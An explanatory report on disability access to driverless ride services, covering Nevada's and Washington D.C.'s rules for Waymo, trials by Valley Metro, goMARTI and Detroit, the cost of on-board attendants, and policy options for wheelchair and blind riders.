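Waymo would owe about $1.8 million a year if it paid ten cents on each California ride at September's volume. At the price a van company quoted Uber for New Orleans, that would pay for about seven vans. If California extended its standards to Waymo, the 75 percent completion rate would be too lenient, because a company at that rate fails a quarter of wheelchair-accessible vehicle requests, while Waymo fails 4.5 percent of requests overall.

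### A checklist for officials

The legal test of equivalent service lists what to compare, but an official also needs to know what evidence to ask for.

| Measure | What to obtain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Median and 90th percentile from request to arrival, by hour and district, with failed requests included | The operator gives an average for completed trips only |
| Refusals | Requests that found no WAV and, separately, requests that the operator or driver refused | A failure rate well above the rate for ordinary cars |
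| Fares | The full price of the same trip in each service | A taxi meter replaces the app's fare and comes to more |
| Hours | Results of requests late at night and early in the morning | WAVs stop running while the robotaxis continue |
| Area | Trips in both directions, including from the edge of the service area | The rider can get there but not back |
| Airport trips | A WAV pickup at the terminal | Only the robotaxis serve the airport |
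| Booking steps | The number of steps, and whether any of them needs a phone call | The rider has to book with another company |
| Wheelchair limits | The heaviest and largest wheelchair that each van can take | The operator does not know |

The ADA's list does not mention wheelchair limits, but one Las Vegas company's 300-pound maximum was enough to rule out Kelsey Brickl's chair.

The return trip deserves particular attention in testing, because a city could pass a test at noon and still leave disabled passengers without an accessible ride home at night. Che gives the example of Uklon, a Ukrainian ride-hailing company whose accessible cars in Kyiv and Lviv stop running at 10 p.m., so a diner who needs one has to watch the clock.

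Officials should also test the service by requesting an ordinary car and a WAV for the same trip at the same time. They need few attempts to catch a frequent failure. If a quarter of WAV requests fail, 11 attempts have a 96 percent chance of including at least one failure. If 10 percent fail, 29 attempts have a 95 percent chance. Wheelchair users should make the requests and take the rides, because a canceled test would keep a scarce van from somebody who needs it.

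### The Nevada case

Nevada's law on driverless services requires much less than the checklist. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026), a company must let passengers say that they need a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi. If it cannot provide one, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available". The law sets no limit on the wait, and a company is excused if nobody else has a suitable vehicle.

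The law also forbids charging someone with a physical disability extra for "transportation services". But it defines those services as travel in a fully autonomous vehicle, so on a literal reading the rule does not cover the price of the substitute. The ADA still bars the taxi company from charging a disabled passenger more than its other customers, but it does not bar the company from charging more than Waymo does.

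In June, the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) gave people with a direct and substantial interest until July 16 to protest Waymo's application. The Authority approved applications from Waymo, Tesla and Uber's subsidiary Aviari on August 20. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), the Authority would issue each permit only after its staff had verified that the company met conditions including accessibility.

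On August 26, Brickl petitioned the Authority to reconsider and to pause Waymo's rollout until the company showed how it would serve people like her. Streetsblog reported that she focused on Waymo because Tesla had said it was developing an accessible vehicle and Uber had only a small share of the driverless market. At the time, Waymo had no contract with a WAV provider in Nevada.

The Authority replied that someone who was not a party to the case could challenge its decision only in court. Streetsblog objected that state law allows petitions for reversal within 15 days, and Brickl had filed hers after six. Both claims could be right if only parties may file those petitions. Brickl told Corbin Girnus that, given her disabilities, she could not realistically bring an emergency lawsuit in Nevada. The July deadline would not have helped her much either, because a New Yorker planning a fall vacation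 has little reason to read a Nevada regulator's notices in June.

Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was assessing how to go beyond them. It did not directly answer Corbin Girnus's questions about its plan, and the Authority said only that companies had to address the issue before getting a final permit. Brickl wanted to know which company Waymo would send people to, and whether that company could carry a complex power wheelchair.

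Waymo opened to the public around the Strip on September 14, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. The Authority's staff must therefore have accepted some arrangement for wheelchair users, probably the referral to three taxi companies. That answers Brickl's first question, but her second is still open because Waymo's help page gives no weight limits for the taxis.

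Waymo began serving the Las Vegas airport in October, according to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*. Other visitors can now take a robotaxi from the terminal to the Strip, the trip Brickl struggled to book at a reasonable price. No ruling on Brickl's petition appears to have been reported.

A complaint about a failed trip may work better than a challenge to the permit. The Authority can inspect a company's trip records when it needs them to investigate a complaint, and can fine the company or suspend its permit. A wheelchair user who called all three taxi companies and got no ride would have a specific case, and nobody could dispute her standing to bring it. The records would remain confidential, so other riders might never learn what the Authority found.

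Brickl also fears that robotaxis will weaken existing accessible transportation. Waymo's arrangement in Las Vegas depends on taxi companies that it competes with. In San Diego, the transit agency that regulates taxis protested Waymo's expansion partly because it expected harm to the taxi trade, but the California commission's staff ruled that concern outside the scope of their review. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to ensure that Waymo's arrival did not worsen existing inequities for disabled and older people. If lost business cut the number of idle WAVs in the invented city from six to three, the average distance to the nearest one would grow from 2.0 to 2.9 miles.

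## Trials with transit agencies and with attendants on board

Waymo offers riders in San Francisco either a car with no employee in it or a human-driven van. Transit agencies have mostly tried self-driving vehicles with an employee on board. Berg, Cregger and Machek (2022), in *Accessibility in Transit Bus Automation*, reviewed American trials for the federal government and found that access for disabled passengers relied heavily on this employee. The ADA applies to every trial open to the public, so even an experimental service needs a ramp.

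In the main trials, the employee on board was a safety driver. Staff also rode in the self-driving vehicles that carried Swedish children and, in Tokyo, Paralympic athletes.

### Valley Metro and Waymo

Valley Metro, the transit agency for the Phoenix area, runs a program called RideChoice that subsidizes taxi, Uber and Lyft rides for people who qualify for paratransit or are 65 or older. From September 15, 2019 to March 15, 2020, participants could also choose a Waymo Chrysler Pacifica minivan with a safety driver at the wheel. Thirty of them took 1,131 Waymo rides.

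Participants in the Valley Metro–Waymo trial liked the service. *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (Stopher, Magassy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 70 percent of Waymo users strongly agreed that they felt safe in its vehicles, compared with 29 percent for other RideChoice vehicles. Fifty-nine percent said they were making more trips. During the trial, participants took only 501 rides with the other RideChoice companies.

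The low price probably explains some of this enthusiasm. Waymo rides cost a flat $3, while the other companies charged another $2 for each mile beyond eight. The 187 Waymo rides longer than eight miles averaged 10.9 miles, which would have cost about $8.80 with the other companies. Participants also received incentives for riding Waymo, and the minivans were new. Rides peaked in November and December and then fell, but about 17 people still rode each month in early 2020, so novelty doesn't explain all of the enthusiasm.

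The researchers had hoped to recruit 50 riders and a comparison group of 25. Only 72 people volunteered and 51 completed the first survey, so the comparison group was nine people who never took a Waymo. Most of those nine wanted to go somewhere outside Waymo's service area. They differed from the riders before the trial began, so comparing the two groups can't show how much Waymo changed anyone's travel.

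The trial accepted only people who could walk, had a recent smartphone, and lived and mostly traveled within Waymo's area. Even so, about 22 percent of the Waymo users said they needed a driver's help with tasks such as getting in or loading groceries. Two people in the focus groups sometimes used wheelchairs. One could not get into the minivan with a power wheelchair, and the other had to put his chair in the cabin, although the cargo area would have been easier.

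For riders, this trial was closer to a driverless service than the later trials were. They learned to ignore the safety driver, and several were glad they didn't have to talk. When a Waymo dropped off a visually impaired rider outside a Wendy's instead of the Home Depot behind it, remote support sent another vehicle to take the rider to the store's door.

A parent in one of the focus groups said their son would feel awkward without an attendant, even though he did not want to interact with one.

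### Ramp-equipped vans in Minnesota and Detroit

The longest trial took place in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, a town of about 11,000 people that gets about 60 inches of snow a year. The self-driving company May Mobility ran free on-demand rides there under the name goMARTI. Three of its five vans were wheelchair-accessible, according to Turnbull, Higgins and Gick (2023), in *Automated Shuttles and Buses for All Users*. The state transportation department's final report, MnDOT (2025), covers the 27 months from October 2022. The vans carried 18,698 riders in that time, counting each person every time they rode, and 891 individuals booked at least one completed ride. The average wait in 2024 was nine minutes.

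An operator sat in the driver's seat on every trip. Operators also loaded passengers in wheelchairs and secured their chairs, which no self-driving vehicle could do. The software's share of the driving rose from 31 percent in January 2023 to over 90 percent in most months of 2024, but the vans could not drive themselves below 0°F because one of their sensors stopped working. Operators did all the driving on 24 days in 2023 and seven in 2024. Without them, passengers who couldn't walk to a store in the snow would have had no ride on those days.

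Several of the changes that helped disabled riders were unrelated to self-driving. Older and disabled residents said that even a short walk to a stop kept them from riding, so the team moved stops to the doors of senior housing, a clinic and shops. It also shifted eight stops by 10 to 20 feet to avoid snowbanks. A local call center answered 3,306 calls and booked 1,524 completed rides, roughly one in seven of all completed rides. Calls rose along with ridership, although the organizers had wondered whether they would decline as people got used to the app. An operator that takes bookings only by app would probably lose some of these passengers.

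One rider with a traumatic brain injury wrote that the ordinary bus had been so unpredictable that they had given up medical and social appointments. They had since attended six appointments. Other people still could not use goMARTI for weekday morning appointments, because it started at 2 p.m. from Tuesday to Friday and did not run on Mondays.

Riders gave the service four or five stars on about 99 percent of the rides they rated. They rated only 15 percent of rides, all of them free and booked through the app. The ratings also exclude people who could not reach a stop.

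Detroit's trial focused more directly on disabled people. According to the City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* (2025), May Mobility ran three vehicles, two of them wheelchair-accessible, for residents who were disabled or over 62. A safety driver was always at the wheel. The service ran from June 2024 to June 2025 and provided just over 4,000 free rides, or about 11 a day. More than 600 people enrolled but only 150 rode, and repeat users took 96 percent of the trips. The average wait was 10 minutes.

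The city did not explain why three-quarters of the people who enrolled never rode. Some may have lived too far from any of the 128 stops, and others may have signed up just in case. An operator would probably learn more from surveying those 450 people than from the 700 reviews, which averaged five stars.

When the trial ended, the city had to find other transportation for its disabled riders until a permanent service could begin. Agencies should arrange this before a trial starts, because losing the service is hardest on the riders who depend on it most.

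### Shuttles at hospitals, parks and stadiums

The Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority (VTA) tried to automate more of the operator's work. It planned to run an electric shuttle, the Olli, between the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto and a nearby transit center (Federal Transit Administration, 2021). The manufacturer, Local Motors, added a powered ramp and cameras meant to detect when a passenger was using a mobility device (Mass Transit, *Local Motors debuts new accessibility features in partnership with SCVTA*). The project also planned an automated securement system that the rider could start. By May 2021 the partners had tested the ramp at a site in San Jose (The Auto Channel, *Local Motors debuts new accessibility features to aid US Veterans*, 2021). Local Motors closed in January 2022. The 2021 accounts cover plans and ramp tests, so they offer no evidence of how well veterans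 could have used the shuttle.

In the summer of 2021, Olli shuttles in Yellowstone National Park carried 10,057 passengers, of whom 18 needed the ramp. These older vehicles had no built-in ramp, and staff needed about seven minutes to set one up, help the passenger in, secure the wheelchair and put the ramp away. Only 0.2 percent of passengers needed the ramp, but about 1.5 percent of Americans use wheelchairs or scooters. Some wheelchair users probably did not visit the park or did not try the shuttle, so such a figure is a poor basis for estimating demand.

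At the Wright Brothers National Memorial in North Carolina, staff recorded 191 uses of the ramp that same year but were not aware of any wheelchair users on board, and the passenger survey had no question about this. Turnbull and colleagues report that the evaluators suggested the ramp may have helped older people and others who have trouble with steps.

In Arlington, Texas, Turnbull and colleagues interviewed disabled people before and after rides in May Mobility's shuttles. Wheelchair users worried about getting a different vehicle and service from everyone else, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Use Similar Vehicle Types for All User Groups in Automated Shuttle Services* (2024). This is more likely to happen when only some vans have ramps, even if the same company runs them all.

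| Trial | Who was on board | Use | Work done by technology | Work done by staff on board | Left out from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley Metro and Waymo, 2019–2020 | Safety driver | 1,131 rides by 30 people | Driving, booking, help in finding the car | Monitoring the driving | Full-time wheelchair users; people without a recent smartphone |
| goMARTI, 2022–2024 | Safety driver | 18,698 riders | Most of the driving; app booking | Ramp, securement, driving in bad weather | People who needed to travel on weekday mornings |
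| Detroit, 2024–2025 | Safety driver | 4,000 rides by 150 people | Driving | Assisting riders, taking over the driving | People who could not reach a stop |
| Yellowstone, 2021 | Staff member | 10,057 passengers, 18 using the ramp | Driving | Ramp and securement | Nobody by rule, but the ramp was slow |

### Results that depend on the safety driver

None of these trials can show how disabled passengers would manage alone. In the Valley Metro surveys, 70 to 80 percent of respondents said they would ride without a safety driver, but they had volunteered to try the technology. Berg and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which transit riders with disabilities were less willing than other riders to use an automated vehicle, particularly if they used on-demand services. In the focus groups, some people who were happy with Waymo still worried about what they would do if something went wrong with nobody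 else in the car.

The trials were also too small to provide much evidence about emergencies. If a passenger has a seizure or a severe panic attack on one ride in 5,000, there was an 80 percent chance that none would occur in the 1,131 rides of the Valley Metro trial. The larger Minnesota trial would probably have included a few, but an operator would have been there to deal with them.

An agency could run a better trial without many more riders. It could recruit people who use power wheelchairs and people with cognitive disabilities, then randomly assign half to get the service immediately and half to get it six months later. The second group would provide the comparison that Valley Metro lacked, as long as both groups paid the same fares for their other rides. Staff could follow the driverless vehicle in another car, close enough to help but out of the passenger's sight, and record each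 time they had to step in. The agency would learn much more from the number of interventions for each type of passenger than from a satisfaction score.

### What an attendant costs

Driverless service saves money mainly by removing the driver's wages. An attendant on board adds back a similar wage, and the operator still has to pay for the technology.

The fleet operator's quote in the New Orleans case against Uber works out to $51 an hour for a wheelchair-accessible van and its driver. If that van carried 1.3 riders per service hour, as Minnesota's vans did, it would cost $39 per trip. This is close to the average for American paratransit, which the Government Accountability Office put at $29.30 per trip in 2010, or roughly $45 in today's money.

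The quote did not list wages separately, so suppose the driver accounts for $30 of the $51 and the van and overhead for $21. Suppose also that an attendant earns as much as a driver, and that the self-driving equipment and remote staff add $10 an hour. In the table, one passenger in five needs physical help.

| Arrangement | Cost of a trip with help | Average cost of all trips |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven vans for everyone | $39 | $39 |
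| Driverless vans, nobody on board | Not available | $24, but a fifth of passengers cannot ride |
| Driverless vans, attendant on every ride | $47 | $47 |
| Driverless vans, attendant on request (one trip an hour) | $54 | $30 |
| Driverless vans, attendant at a busy stop (three passengers an hour) | $34 | $26 |
| Driverless vans, plus human-driven vans for passengers who need help | $39 | $27 |

Putting an attendant on every ride is the most expensive option because the operator pays for both a person and the technology. Even if the attendant cost only $20 an hour, the attendant and the self-driving equipment would cost as much as the driver they replaced.

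Sending an attendant only on request makes the average driverless trip cheaper than a trip in a human-driven van, as long as fewer than about half of passengers need help. That is probably true of ordinary robotaxi customers, but perhaps not of paratransit riders. For passengers who need help, though, a human-driven van costs $15 less than a driverless van and a separate attendant. The attendant spends part of each hour traveling between passengers, and would have to help about two an hour for the two options to cost the same.

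Attendants at busy stops, such as a hospital entrance, can reach that number, but they help at only one end of the trip. If an attendant at each end helped three passengers an hour, the trip would cost $44.

These comparisons depend on their assumptions. If the self-driving equipment and remote staff cost $30 an hour instead of $10, the driverless van would save nothing even with no staff on board. If the human-driven vans were only half as busy, each of their trips would cost $78, and attendants on request would be cheaper. Low use is a real risk for a small fleet that carries only wheelchair users.

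An attendant on every vehicle makes more sense in a shuttle that carries many people. If ten passengers an hour share the cost, the attendant adds $3 to each fare. In Grand Rapids, only 8 percent of rides were shared in 2024, so an attendant there would usually have served one party at a time. Attendants do not need to drive, so an operator could hire people whose disabilities keep them from getting a license.

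The trials cost far more than any figure in the table. Detroit's contract was worth $2.4 million, or about $600 per ride, and the project also had other grants. At $45 per trip, the same money would have paid for about 53,000 ordinary paratransit trips. Much of it presumably went on setting up a new service, and the three vehicles gave only 11 rides a day between them, so they were idle most of the time. The cost per ride is not a good guide to what a mature service would cost, but an agency should not describe a trial like this as a saving.

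### Driverless paratransit

Paratransit is the obvious place to look for savings because each trip is so expensive. Access Services, the paratransit agency for Los Angeles County, planned an automated accessible shuttle over three miles between a light rail station and a veterans' hospital, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *LRT-VA Automated Vehicle Shuttle Service* (2021). A shuttle on a fixed corridor would replace only a small part of paratransit service.

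A transit agency cannot replace its paratransit vans with robotaxis alone, because it must serve everyone who qualifies, including people who need to stay in their wheelchairs and people who need help walking to the door. RideChoice avoided this problem because it was an optional addition to paratransit. People who qualified for Valley Metro's paratransit could still use that service, which provided more assistance and did not charge for extra miles.

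Driverless rides offered as an optional extra could save an agency money. Valley Metro's longer Waymo rides had an average full price of $17.50, of which the rider paid $3. The remaining $14.50 was less than half the cost of an average paratransit trip at the time. Waymo was still developing its service, so the full price may not have covered its costs.

The saving also depends on how many extra trips people make. An agency that pays $14.50 per ride spends more than before if a passenger replaces one paratransit trip with three robotaxi rides. Most of the Waymo users in the Valley Metro trial said they were making more trips. The extra trips benefit people who had been staying at home, but an agency that promised its board a smaller budget would need to limit subsidized rides. RideChoice allowed 50 a month, which is unlikely to limit spending much.

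An agency that offers both driverless cars and human-driven vans should let passengers choose separately for each direction of a trip. A dialysis patient who is weak after treatment could take a driverless car there and a van home. She should be able to switch the return trip to either service on the same day, because she will not know how weak she is until the treatment ends.

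## Whether to allow driverless services before they can carry everyone

Transit agencies cannot replace paratransit with cars that are unable to carry some passengers. A government that licenses robotaxis has to decide whether a private company may start with such cars, and on what terms. It can set no conditions, require an app that disabled people can use, require a substitute service, require that a share of the vehicles be accessible, set a deadline for accessible vehicles, or prohibit the service until people can ride in their wheelchairs. Washington, D.C., considered most of these options in 2026 and still has no paid driverless service.

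### The Washington bill

Washington, D.C. lets companies test self-driving cars only with an operator inside. On May 1, Councilmember Charles Allen and two colleagues introduced the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), which would let companies sell driverless rides. Allen wrote in the letter presenting the bill that the cars "can better accommodate people with disabilities", but the bill's only accessibility requirement was an app or website through which disabled people could "request and receive" rides.

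The city's transportation department could have refused a permit on only three grounds: problems in the testing program, missing information, or an unreasonable safety risk. A company with no plan for wheelchair users would therefore have qualified. Operators would have reported their miles, trips and crashes every quarter, but not how many wheelchair users asked for a ride. A lawyer might have argued that someone who books a car she cannot enter has not "received" a ride, but that would have been a weak basis for a lawsuit.

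The July 13 hearing lasted 10 hours and drew testimony from more than 80 people and organizations (Greg Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, 2026). Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind described feeling free on her first robotaxi ride, in Phoenix. Several wheelchair users wanted the council to add requirements. Heidi Case told NOTUS that they supported other disabled people getting what they needed and wanted operators to have to do more. Kelly Mack, who sits on a city advisory council on accessibility, asked lawmakers to require access because otherwise "it's putting the onus on my community to litigate". Kagan-Kans reported that some wheelchair users wanted to keep the companies out until they had accessible vehicles.

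Jonathan Rogers, the city's for-hire vehicle director, took a position between these two. He called it a "big flaw" that the city had legalized Uber and Lyft over a decade ago without requiring accessible rides, and he wanted the council to require them of driverless services. His department, DFHV (2026), reported that he also asked for a phased rollout, with accessibility included from the start.

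Waymo told NOTUS that it was assessing how to provide "an additional fleet of wheelchair accessible vehicles" if the city let it operate there. Tesla cited the accessible vehicle it says it is developing. Industry witnesses objected mainly to a tax of 15 cents a mile, a limit of 200 cars per operator and a ban on paid rides until 2028, according to Fischer and Reinstein (2026) in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*. Most of the opposition came from unions and ride-hailing drivers, who feared for street safety and the jobs of some 35,000 gig workers.

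Allen released a much stricter revision on November 10. Two days later his committee voted the bill down (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The council's two-year session ends this month, so supporters will need a new bill in 2027.

| Condition | Disabled riders who gain at launch | Who waits | Where governments or companies tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blind riders; people who can load their own wheelchairs | Anyone who needs a ramp or a person's help | Atlanta, where Waymo launched with no alternative for wheelchair users |
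| Accessible app | The same people, with a better guarantee that they can book | The same | Washington's bill as introduced, which failed |
| Substitute service | Also wheelchair users, in vans with drivers | Wheelchair users who want to ride alone | Nevada (referral only); San Francisco and Los Angeles (Waymo's vans) |
| Fixed share or deadline | Blind riders at launch | Wheelchair users, until the date | Washington's taxis; its revised robotaxi bill, which failed |
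| Wheelchair access first | Nobody until the vehicle exists | Everyone | Washington today, in effect |

### No conditions, or only an accessible app

Several states no longer let their cities decide whether to allow driverless services. Wheelchair Travel traces this to the arrival of Uber and Lyft, when state legislatures passed laws that stopped local governments from regulating ride-hailing. Ohio did so in 2015 and Florida in 2017. Neither law required wheelchair access, and neither state has wheelchair-accessible Uber or Lyft service.

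Georgia has a similar ride-hailing law and another that forbids rules limiting the authority to operate driverless vehicles. When Waymo announced its Atlanta service in 2024, disabled residents expected human-driven vans like those in San Francisco, but the company launched without them. In Missouri, the House voted 96 to 48 for a bill that would bar cities from setting any requirements for driverless services, "including performance standards". If it became law, St. Louis could not limit how long wheelchair users wait for a van.

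These laws do not fully explain why Atlanta has no vans. California cities also have little power over robotaxis, because state agencies issue the permits, but Waymo offers vans in San Francisco and Los Angeles. California officials can ask for vans, and companies need their approval to expand. A state that bars local rules and sets none of its own gives up both local and state pressure on companies. Disabled passengers can still enforce the ADA, but only by suing or persuading the Justice Department to sue.

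Blind people in Atlanta did gain from the launch. They mainly need a service that works without sight, and a government can require that at little cost. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) proposed that apps meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard for websites and apps. It also asked for accessible controls inside the car, emergency communication that disabled people can use, and exit routes. Deafblind passengers cannot use a loudspeaker or a screen, so they may need to reach the operator through their own phones.

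A rule that covers only the app would miss much of this. Waymo's app already works with screen readers, so the Washington bill would have required nothing new of Waymo, though it might have helped riders of a less careful competitor. The car's interior is a better target for early regulation. A company can correct its app overnight, but moving a door release that a blind passenger cannot find means altering every car. For the same reason, the Foundation urged the council to act before thousands of vehicles were on the road.

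### Human-driven vans from the first day

The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board wanted a substitute service in place before Waymo's launch. In its March letter, the board recommended that at least 10 percent of the fleet be wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs), available around the clock, with the same wait times as other cars. It also asked for a dedicated ADA hotline, a formal complaint procedure, regular audits and a yearly report on grievances, beginning in June 2027.

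A 10 percent share would probably not produce equal waits. If an operator has 90 ordinary cars, half of them busy, and 10 vans, all idle, the nearest van will on average be about twice as far away as the nearest car. If a city has to choose between the two demands, it should keep the one about waits, because waits are what passengers experience and the company can then find the cheapest way to comply.

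The board addressed its letter to the mayor, the council and the transit system, none of which issues Waymo's permit. A California city can bargain over things it controls, such as curb space and charging sites on public land, but it probably cannot set a 10 percent share by ordinance.

Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* welcomed the announcement that Waymo was coming, provided the city council held the company to its promises. Tom Stenson, the group's deputy legal director, wanted accessible options to be "a guarantee, not just a PR talking point". A company can cut back a voluntary service without notice, and one that offers vans to win over a city council has less reason to pay for them once it has a permit.

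The usual objection is that human-driven vans, allowed as a substitute, would become permanent. If they satisfy the law, an operator saves little by replacing them with accessible robotaxis. Suppose a robotaxi company took over a tenth of the 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides that Washington's taxis provide in a year. The cost estimates for human-driven and driverless vans differ by $15 a ride, so using driverless vans would save the company about $250,000 a year, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a vehicle. The company would need many such cities, or a legal requirement, to justify the investment.

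Substitute service is still the only condition that gives wheelchair users some service on the first day without making anyone else wait. A company can hire a van fleet in months. Nevada's weaker requirement, a referral to another company, did not prevent Waymo from opening in Las Vegas within a month of the regulators' approval.

### Shares and deadlines

Allen's revised bill would have required operators to start adding wheelchair-accessible robotaxis by January 1, 2032. If one entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, operators would have faced an earlier deadline, 18 months after the for-hire department certified it. By 2034, a fifth of each fleet would have had to be accessible, the same share the city requires of taxi companies.

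The revision also limited each operator to 200 cars and the city to 800. A fifth of those fleets is 40 accessible cars per company and 160 citywide. No carmaker would design a vehicle to sell only 160, so Washington was in practice relying on some other place to create the market first.

The 18-month rule would have favored the first company to put an accessible vehicle into service. If Tesla had put its promised vehicle into service in Texas, Waymo would have had 18 months to match it in Washington or leave. A company with no accessible vehicle would have had a reason to hope that nobody else built one, but it could not have stopped a competitor from doing so.

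Even at 20 percent, wheelchair users would have waited longer than others, because the nearest accessible car would usually have been farther away. The revised bill separately required the for-hire department to eliminate this gap in wait times across robotaxis, taxis and ride-hailing. Greg Rogers does not describe how the department was to do it.

The first version of the bill set aside none of the money raised from operators specifically for disabled passengers. The revision set aside a quarter of it for improving their transportation in the first three years, and half after that. Allen also halved the tax to 7.5 cents a mile, so the amounts would have been modest. If 800 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year, the tax would have raised $2.4 million before the city's own costs. A quarter of that would pay for about 15,000 trips at $39, the estimate for a human-driven accessible van. Those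 trips would be a useful addition to the taxis' 166,000, but could not replace them if taxi companies failed.

A required share of trips can fail to improve wheelchair access if other kinds of vehicles count toward it. At a hearing of the NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission (2025), an official explained that Uber and Lyft must send a share of trips to vehicles that are either zero-emission or wheelchair-accessible, and that this share rises each year until it reaches 100% in 2030. A robotaxi company with an all-electric fleet and no ramps would comply without carrying anyone in a wheelchair, so a city that copied New York's rule for driverless services would have to separate the two requirements.

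Deadlines also slip, as when New York missed the 2020 date in its settlement over accessible yellow cabs. But by then the accessible share of the cabs was many times the roughly 2 percent it had been when advocates sued, a better result than most voluntary programs have achieved.

### What a delay costs blind riders

Drivers refuse Olivia Norman, who uses a guide dog, about half the time. If she completes one round trip a week, she can expect roughly 100 refusals a year. Driverless cars have no driver to refuse her, so advocates can describe quite precisely the harm of each year that a city keeps them out.

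The damage also goes beyond lost trips. In 2022 research by the Foundation and Guide Dogs for the Blind, cited in the Foundation's testimony, some handlers thought they would not get another dog after their current one retired because ride-hailing drivers had made traveling with a dog so difficult. About 17,000 District residents have a vision disability, but only a minority of blind adults use guide dogs, and the others have less to gain from driverless services.

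Greg Rogers estimated that paid service in Washington would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed the revised bill this year. The bill's fleet limit would also have weakened the benefit. *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), testimony from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the technology, used a simulation tool to estimate average waits. It put them at more than 30 minutes with 200 cars per operator, and about 15 minutes with two operators running 600 each. If these estimates are roughly right, a guide-dog user who orders an Uber, is refused and orders another may still get home sooner than one who waits for a robotaxi, although the robotaxi rider would be spared the uncertainty and insult of a refusal.

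A wheelchair-accessible robotaxi could be years away, so the harm caused by delay is a strong argument against keeping robotaxis out until one exists. That argument is weak when applied to conditions a company can meet at launch. For example, requiring Waymo to hire vans with drivers would not make Norman worse off.

Blind people's organizations differ in how much they press for wheelchair access while supporting driverless services. The National Federation of the Blind has concentrated on getting the cars onto the road. Its Virginia affiliate backed HB 1125, a state bill to permit commercial driverless service, because removing the driver removes "a key source of discrimination" (*2026 Legislative Priorities from the blind of Virginia*). The American Foundation for the Blind asked the federal government to encourage the service and also to require a growing number of wheelchair-accessible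 vehicles, leading eventually to accessible robotaxis. The American Council of the Blind has praised the cars, but it also signed a December 2025 letter asking Congress for access for wheelchair users, as did the Foundation and the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities organized the letter, and the Federation is not among the signers.

Most of the organizations for blind people and wheelchair users would let driverless service start, and they disagree mainly about what a company should owe to people it cannot yet carry. Press accounts of the Washington hearing often exaggerate the division between the two groups.

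### Whether ride-hailing weakened accessible taxis

Wheelchair users who want conditions placed on driverless services cite what happened when Uber and Lyft began operating without any. They make two claims, one better supported than the other.

The claim that ride-hailing companies did little for wheelchair users is well supported. If taxis provided 166,000 accessible rides in Washington last year and that was 96 percent of the total, all other for-hire services together provided about 7,000, or 19 a day, even though ride-hailing companies had operated there for more than a decade. Mack told NOTUS that when she orders an accessible Uber or Lyft, she expects most rides to be canceled. In 2024, Uber settled part of a discrimination lawsuit by agreeing to give drivers incentives to provide accessible rides. Mack was thinking of this kind of litigation when she asked the council to act first.

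The claim that ride-hailing also shrank accessible taxi service is plausible but poorly documented. Accessible taxis also carry other passengers, so when those passengers switch to ride-hailing, drivers earn less, some quit, and wheelchair users have fewer cabs. Mack and Case told Kagan-Kans that getting around had been getting easier until about 10 years ago and had become harder since. Wheelchair Travel reports that there are fewer wheelchair taxis now than in 2010, but gives no count. The pandemic also drove many taxi drivers out of the trade. Jonathan Rogers's department knows how many accessible taxi rides the city had in 2025. If it published the same figure for every year since 2010, the council could see when the decline began and how large it was.

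Washington still has an accessible taxi service because it requires one and helps to pay for it. Yellow Cab recently used a city grant program to add five new Toyota Sienna minivans that carry passengers in their wheelchairs. If robotaxis took a large share of ordinary taxi customers, the city would need to increase those grants, whatever caused the earlier losses. Setting the fee on robotaxi trips according to how much funding the accessible taxis need would be safer than dividing up the revenue from a general tax.

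### Whether a city can require a vehicle that nobody makes

Waymo says it cannot buy a suitable accessible vehicle, and the disability coalition has given this claim some support by telling Congress that no purpose-built wheelchair-accessible passenger vehicle is on sale in the United States. The last one, the MV-1, went out of production in 2016. A rule requiring robotaxis to be accessible immediately would therefore effectively ban them.

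A rule can also create a market if it allows enough time, as the ADA did for buses with ramps. Since 2000, London has required all black cabs to be wheelchair accessible. Drivers who want a license have to buy a suitable cab, so a manufacturer builds one. The current model has a ramp and a battery. It also has a small gasoline engine to recharge the battery, some large power wheelchairs don't fit, and it isn't sold in the United States. But it weakens the claim that a modern vehicle cannot combine a battery with a ramp. The Chinese group Geely owns both the cab's manufacturer and Zeekr, which built the Ojai for Waymo, so Waymo was buying from a corporate group that already knew how to design an accessible taxi.

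Advocates also argue that nobody will build an accessible robotaxi without a mandate. That is slightly overstated, because Cruise designed one voluntarily and Tesla says it is working on another, but neither has carried a paying passenger. Wheelchair Travel reports that Waymo has no plans for an accessible robotaxi. Companies start voluntary projects for goodwill and can drop them when money is short.

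A single city's influence depends on how many cars a company would run there. A Washington fleet of 200 would be 1 percent of the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027, and a company would sooner skip the city than design a vehicle for it. If New York, Boston and Chicago adopted the same rule, a company would lose much more business by skipping them all. Allen seemed to have this in mind when he told the hearing, "What we do will set precedent for a lot of other cities", according to Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026).

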